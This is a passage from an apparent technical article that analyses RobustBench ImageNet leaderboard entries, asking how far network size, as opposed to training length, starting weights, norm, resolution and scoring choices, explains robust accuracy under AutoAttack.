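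All nineteen leaderboard networks also have higher robust accuracy on the 1,000 images than on the 5,000, by 0.5 to 2.8 points and by 1.6 on average, so the smaller set is apparently a little easier. Comparing one network's score on the first set with another's on the second could therefore introduce an error as large as the difference between two neighbouring sizes. Networks with close scores can even rank differently on the two sets. The ConvNeXt-L of Singh and colleagues is ahead of the one from ARES on the 1,000 images, 60.5% to 60.1%, but behind it on the 5,000, 57.7% to 58.5%.

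In an extreme case from the tutorial by Croce and colleagues, a shortened AutoAttack leaves one network with 52.0% accuracy on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The full attack is stronger, yet it leaves the network with 59.5% accuracy on the complete test set.

### Training length and starting weights

Singh and colleagues trained the leaderboard's ConvNeXt-T for 300 epochs, ConvNeXt-S for 50 and ConvNeXt-B for 250. They also report results for three sizes each of ConvNeXt and ViT, a transformer, after 50 epochs, with and without the convolutional stem. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack on the 5,000 images. The three sizes are T, S and B for ConvNeXt and S, M and B for ViT.

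| Design, 50 epochs each | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 46.5% | 52.3% | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt with convolutional stem | 47.5% | 52.4% | 54.4% |
| ViT | 39.2% | 47.2% | 50.0% |
| ViT with convolutional stem | 44.0% | 48.8% | 52.6% |

Larger ConvNeXts are still more robust when training length is equal, but the gains between sizes change. Among those with the new stem, robust accuracy rises by 4.9 points from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-S and by 2.0 from ConvNeXt-S to ConvNeXt-B. The leaderboard gains are 3.0 and 3.7 points, because the shorter training of ConvNeXt-S makes the first gain too small and the second too large. The total gain from T to B is nearly the same, 6.9 points at equal length and 6.7 on the leaderboard. The comparison at 50 epochs does not include ConvNeXt-L, so the last and smallest gain, from B to L, remains unchecked.

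The starting weights differed less, because each ConvNeXt began from the weights of an ordinary ImageNet classifier of its own size, and those classifiers all came from one published series. Singh and colleagues gave the new stem random weights and trained the whole network on clean images, for 100 epochs at the smallest size and 50 at the others, until its clean accuracy was within about a point of the original. Adversarial training then used two attack steps per image at every size. The batch shrank from 1,392 images to 756 as the models grew, and the stem of ConvNeXt-B has a third layer. The ViTs' starting weights came from different training recipes, so that series isolates the effect of size less well.

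Starting weights and training can matter more than size. ConvNeXt-T with the new stem reached 37.6% after 50 epochs when trained from random weights with random cropping as the only augmentation. Starting from ordinary pretrained weights raised this to 42.2%, heavier augmentation then raised it to 47.5%, and training for 300 epochs raised it to 49.5%. Together, these changes added 11.9 points while the model stayed at 28.6 million parameters. Moving from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-L, which has seven times as many parameters, adds 8.2 points. Starting from a stronger classifier, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, brought no consistent further benefit.

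### Eight series in order of size

Seven other series on the leaderboard each contain one type of network in two or three sizes, trained by one group. XCiT and Swin are transformers, and MIMIR is a training method based on masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. Accuracies are measured on the 5,000 images.

| Series | Parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy | Ratio |
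|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50-2 (2020) | 12, 26, 69 | 25.3%, 35.0%, 38.1% | 0.48, 0.55, 0.56 |
| XCiT-S12, M12, L12 (2022) | 26, 46, 104 | 41.8%, 45.2%, 47.6% | 0.58, 0.61, 0.65 |
| ViT-S, ViT-B, with convolutional stem (2023) | 23, 87 | 48.1%, 54.7% | 0.66, 0.72 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ConvNeXt-L, from ARES (2023) | 89, 198 | 55.8%, 58.5% | 0.73, 0.75 |
| Swin-B, Swin-L, from ARES (2023) | 88, 197 | 56.2%, 59.6% | 0.74, 0.75 |
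| Swin-B, Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | 88, 197 | 55.9%, 59.7% | 0.73, 0.76 |
| Swin-B, Swin-L, from a paper on input gradients (2024) | 88, 197 | 51.6%, 53.8% | 0.66, 0.68 |

The four ConvNeXts form the eighth series, and in all eight the networks rank in order of size, both by robust accuracy and by ratio. If size made no difference, the chance that all eight would rank in order of size by robust accuracy would be 1 in 27,648. Sampling error is therefore not a plausible explanation for the overall trend, although some differences between one size and the next fall within the margin of error. Selective publication could explain the trend, because groups have little reason to submit a large network that does no better than their small one. Groups may also tune their largest network most carefully.

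The comparison of ResNet-50 with WideResNet-50-2 is the closest to the 2016 width experiment, because the second network has the same depth but twice as many filters in its 3 by 3 convolutions. The extra width raises clean accuracy from 64.0% to 68.5% and robust accuracy from 35.0% to 38.1%, but the ratio of robust to clean accuracy rises only from 0.546 to 0.557. Most other series change depth and width together, so their results don't isolate the effect of width.

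### Equal size, different scores

Accuracy follows size far less consistently across families. Three Swin-B networks have 87.8 million parameters each, but on the 1,000 images one from 2022 scores 38.8%, one from the input-gradients paper scores 53.1%, and one trained with MIMIR scores 57.7%. Their ratios are 0.52, 0.67 and 0.74, respectively. The 18.9-point gap between the lowest and highest scores is about five times the largest gain any group got from moving up to Swin-L. The Swin-L from the input-gradients paper has more than twice as many parameters as the MIMIR-trained Swin-B but scores lower, at 55.5%.

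The smallest ConvNeXt scores 50.1%, higher than two versions of WideResNet-50-2 (40.0% and 42.4%), which has 68.9 million parameters. The ViT-S with a convolutional stem scores 49.5% with 22.8 million parameters, while XCiT-L12 and the largest network from *Robust Principles* each score 49.6% with about 104 million.

Over all 21 networks, the rank correlation between parameter count and robust accuracy is 0.67, but much of it comes from the five networks with almost 200 million parameters, which include the four most robust. Without those five, the correlation falls to 0.33. The largest networks are also recent designs with long or elaborate training, so a correlation across families doesn't separate the effect of size from that of other improvements. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cites Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L as examples of what model scaling has achieved. The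 series above support that reading, but most of the gap in robust accuracy between these networks and the ResNets of 2020 also has other causes.

### The present leader

In the leaderboard data of May 2026, the Swin-L trained with MIMIR is first at 59.68% and the Swin-L from ARES is second at 59.56%, a tie given that the difference is six images out of 5,000. The best network without attention layers is the ConvNeXt-L from ARES, at 58.48%. It is the same size as the ARES Swin-L and had a similar training schedule, and the 1.1-point gap between them is within the ordinary margin.

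*VanillaBench* names a different leader, a Swin-L with the MeanSparse modification, which scores 62.12% under plain AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks it third, with a best known robust accuracy of 58.92%. The lower score probably comes from an adapted attack that did better than AutoAttack, as on CIFAR-10, and it is below the score of the ARES network on which MeanSparse builds. The 3.2-point difference between the two scores is about as large as the ARES group's gain from going from Swin-B to Swin-L. *VanillaBench* also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the list may lack stronger networks from the past two years.

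### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of 30 robust ImageNet networks with that of undefended networks of the same architecture. The robust networks are 8.5 points less accurate on average. The largest loss is 20.5 points, and one robust network is 0.4 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart. The best undefended classifier of any design reaches 91.0%, which is 17.9 points above the average for all 30 robust networks and 13.1 points above the average for the ten most robust.

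These reference accuracies come from the networks' original training recipes. *VanillaBench* deliberately excludes newer recipes, which improve the accuracies and would make the loss look greater.

Larger robust networks come closer to the 91.0%. The smallest of the four ConvNeXts falls 18.3 points short and the largest 14.0. But undefended networks usually improve with size too, so the gap between a robust network and its undefended counterpart may narrow by less than this. *VanillaBench* gives averages over all sizes, which do not show whether that gap narrows.

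### Other budgets, norms and resolutions

The ranking applies to only one perturbation budget and one norm. Singh and colleagues trained two of their ConvNeXts for another 25 epochs at 8/255, twice the usual budget. ConvNeXt-T then scored 29.6% and the larger ConvNeXt-B scored 33.2%, a lead of 3.6 points, compared with 4.9 points at 4/255.

The ConvNeXts hardly benefit from size under norms that were not used in training. After 50 epochs each, the three sizes with a convolutional stem score 47.8%, 50.9% and 50.1% under an ℓ2 budget of 2. They score 24.6%, 25.6% and 24.8% under an ℓ1 budget of 75, which limits the sum of all the changes. The corresponding ViTs improve with size, from 47.1% to 54.4% under ℓ2. Changing the small ConvNeXt's stem has a much larger effect than changing its size. After 300 epochs, it scores 48.4% under ℓ2 with the convolutional stem and 38.0% without it, although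 the two versions are within a point of each other under ℓ∞.

Image resolution also affects the score. People who submit an ImageNet model to RobustBench specify how to resize and crop the test images. Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-B on 224×224-pixel images and tested it at five resolutions without further training.

| Budget | 192 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
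| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

At an attack budget of 4/255, testing at 256 pixels instead of 224 adds 1.2 points, which is most of the gain the leaderboard shows from ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-L. This is surprising, because the larger image gives the attacker 31% more values to change, each by the full budget. The improvement in accuracy on unaltered images outweighs that advantage at 4/255, but no longer does at 8/255 and 320 pixels.

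Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They shrank high-resolution photographs to a range of sizes and attacked both standard and robust networks under the ℓ2 norm. Attacks needed less distortion at higher resolutions. The two findings are compatible because Singh and colleagues tested one trained network near its training resolution and counted the images it still classified correctly under ℓ∞ attack, while the 2026 study measured the distortion an attack needed across a wide range of image sizes.

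### Why the entries give no top-5 answer

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and skips an image once one of them has put a wrong class first. In the 50-image example from RobustBench, the network classifies 46 images correctly before any attack. The first attack succeeds on 19 of them, so the second runs only on the other 27. For those 19, the result shows that the true label is no longer ranked first, but not what rank it dropped to.

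The top-1 figure is therefore a lower bound on top-5 robust accuracy. Clean top-5 accuracy would be an upper bound, but the entries omit it. ConvNeXt-T's top-5 robust accuracy could be anywhere from 49.5% up to a limit of at least 72.7%, while ConvNeXt-L's range starts at 57.7%. Because these ranges overlap, ConvNeXt-T could in principle rank above ConvNeXt-L under a top-5 attack. RobustBench distributes the weights of all four ConvNeXts, so anyone with enough computing power could run such an attack on them.

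### Reading two entries

The table compares two models on the leaderboard, ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem and WideResNet-50-2, to examine what their scores imply about size. The accuracies come from the leaderboard entries, and the other data come from Singh and colleagues. "Passes" is the number of times training runs each image forwards and backwards through the network, including the attack steps.

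| | ConvNeXt-T | WideResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | AutoAttack, ℓ∞, 4/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞, 4/255 |
| Training | 300 epochs, two attack steps | 100 epochs, three attack steps |
| Passes per training image | 900 | 400 |
| Parameters | 28.6 million | 68.9 million |
| Operations per image | 4.6 billion | 11.4 billion |
| Clean accuracy | 72.7% | 68.5% |
| Robust accuracy | 49.5% | 38.1% |
| Accuracy ratio | 0.68 | 0.56 |
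| Sample | 5,000 images | 5,000 images |
| Score | Top-1 | Top-1 |

The attack, budget and sample match, so the two robust accuracies are directly comparable. The smaller network, ConvNeXt-T, leads by 11.3 points, well outside the margin of error of about two points. It also has the higher clean accuracy and the higher ratio, so it did not gain robustness by giving up clean accuracy. ConvNeXt-T is the better choice of the two for use against ℓ∞ attacks, and it needs less than half the computation.

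The difference in the training row prevents any conclusion about size. After only 50 epochs from random weights, with light augmentation, the same ConvNeXt-T scored 37.6%, level with WideResNet-50-2. Its lead on the leaderboard depends on how Singh and colleagues trained it, and the entries do not show how WideResNet-50-2 would score after the same training. Given the last row, the result applies only to top-1 accuracy. Comparing ConvNeXt-T with ConvNeXt-S would be a better way to judge the effect of size, provided the comparison allows for ConvNeXt-S having trained for only a sixth as long.
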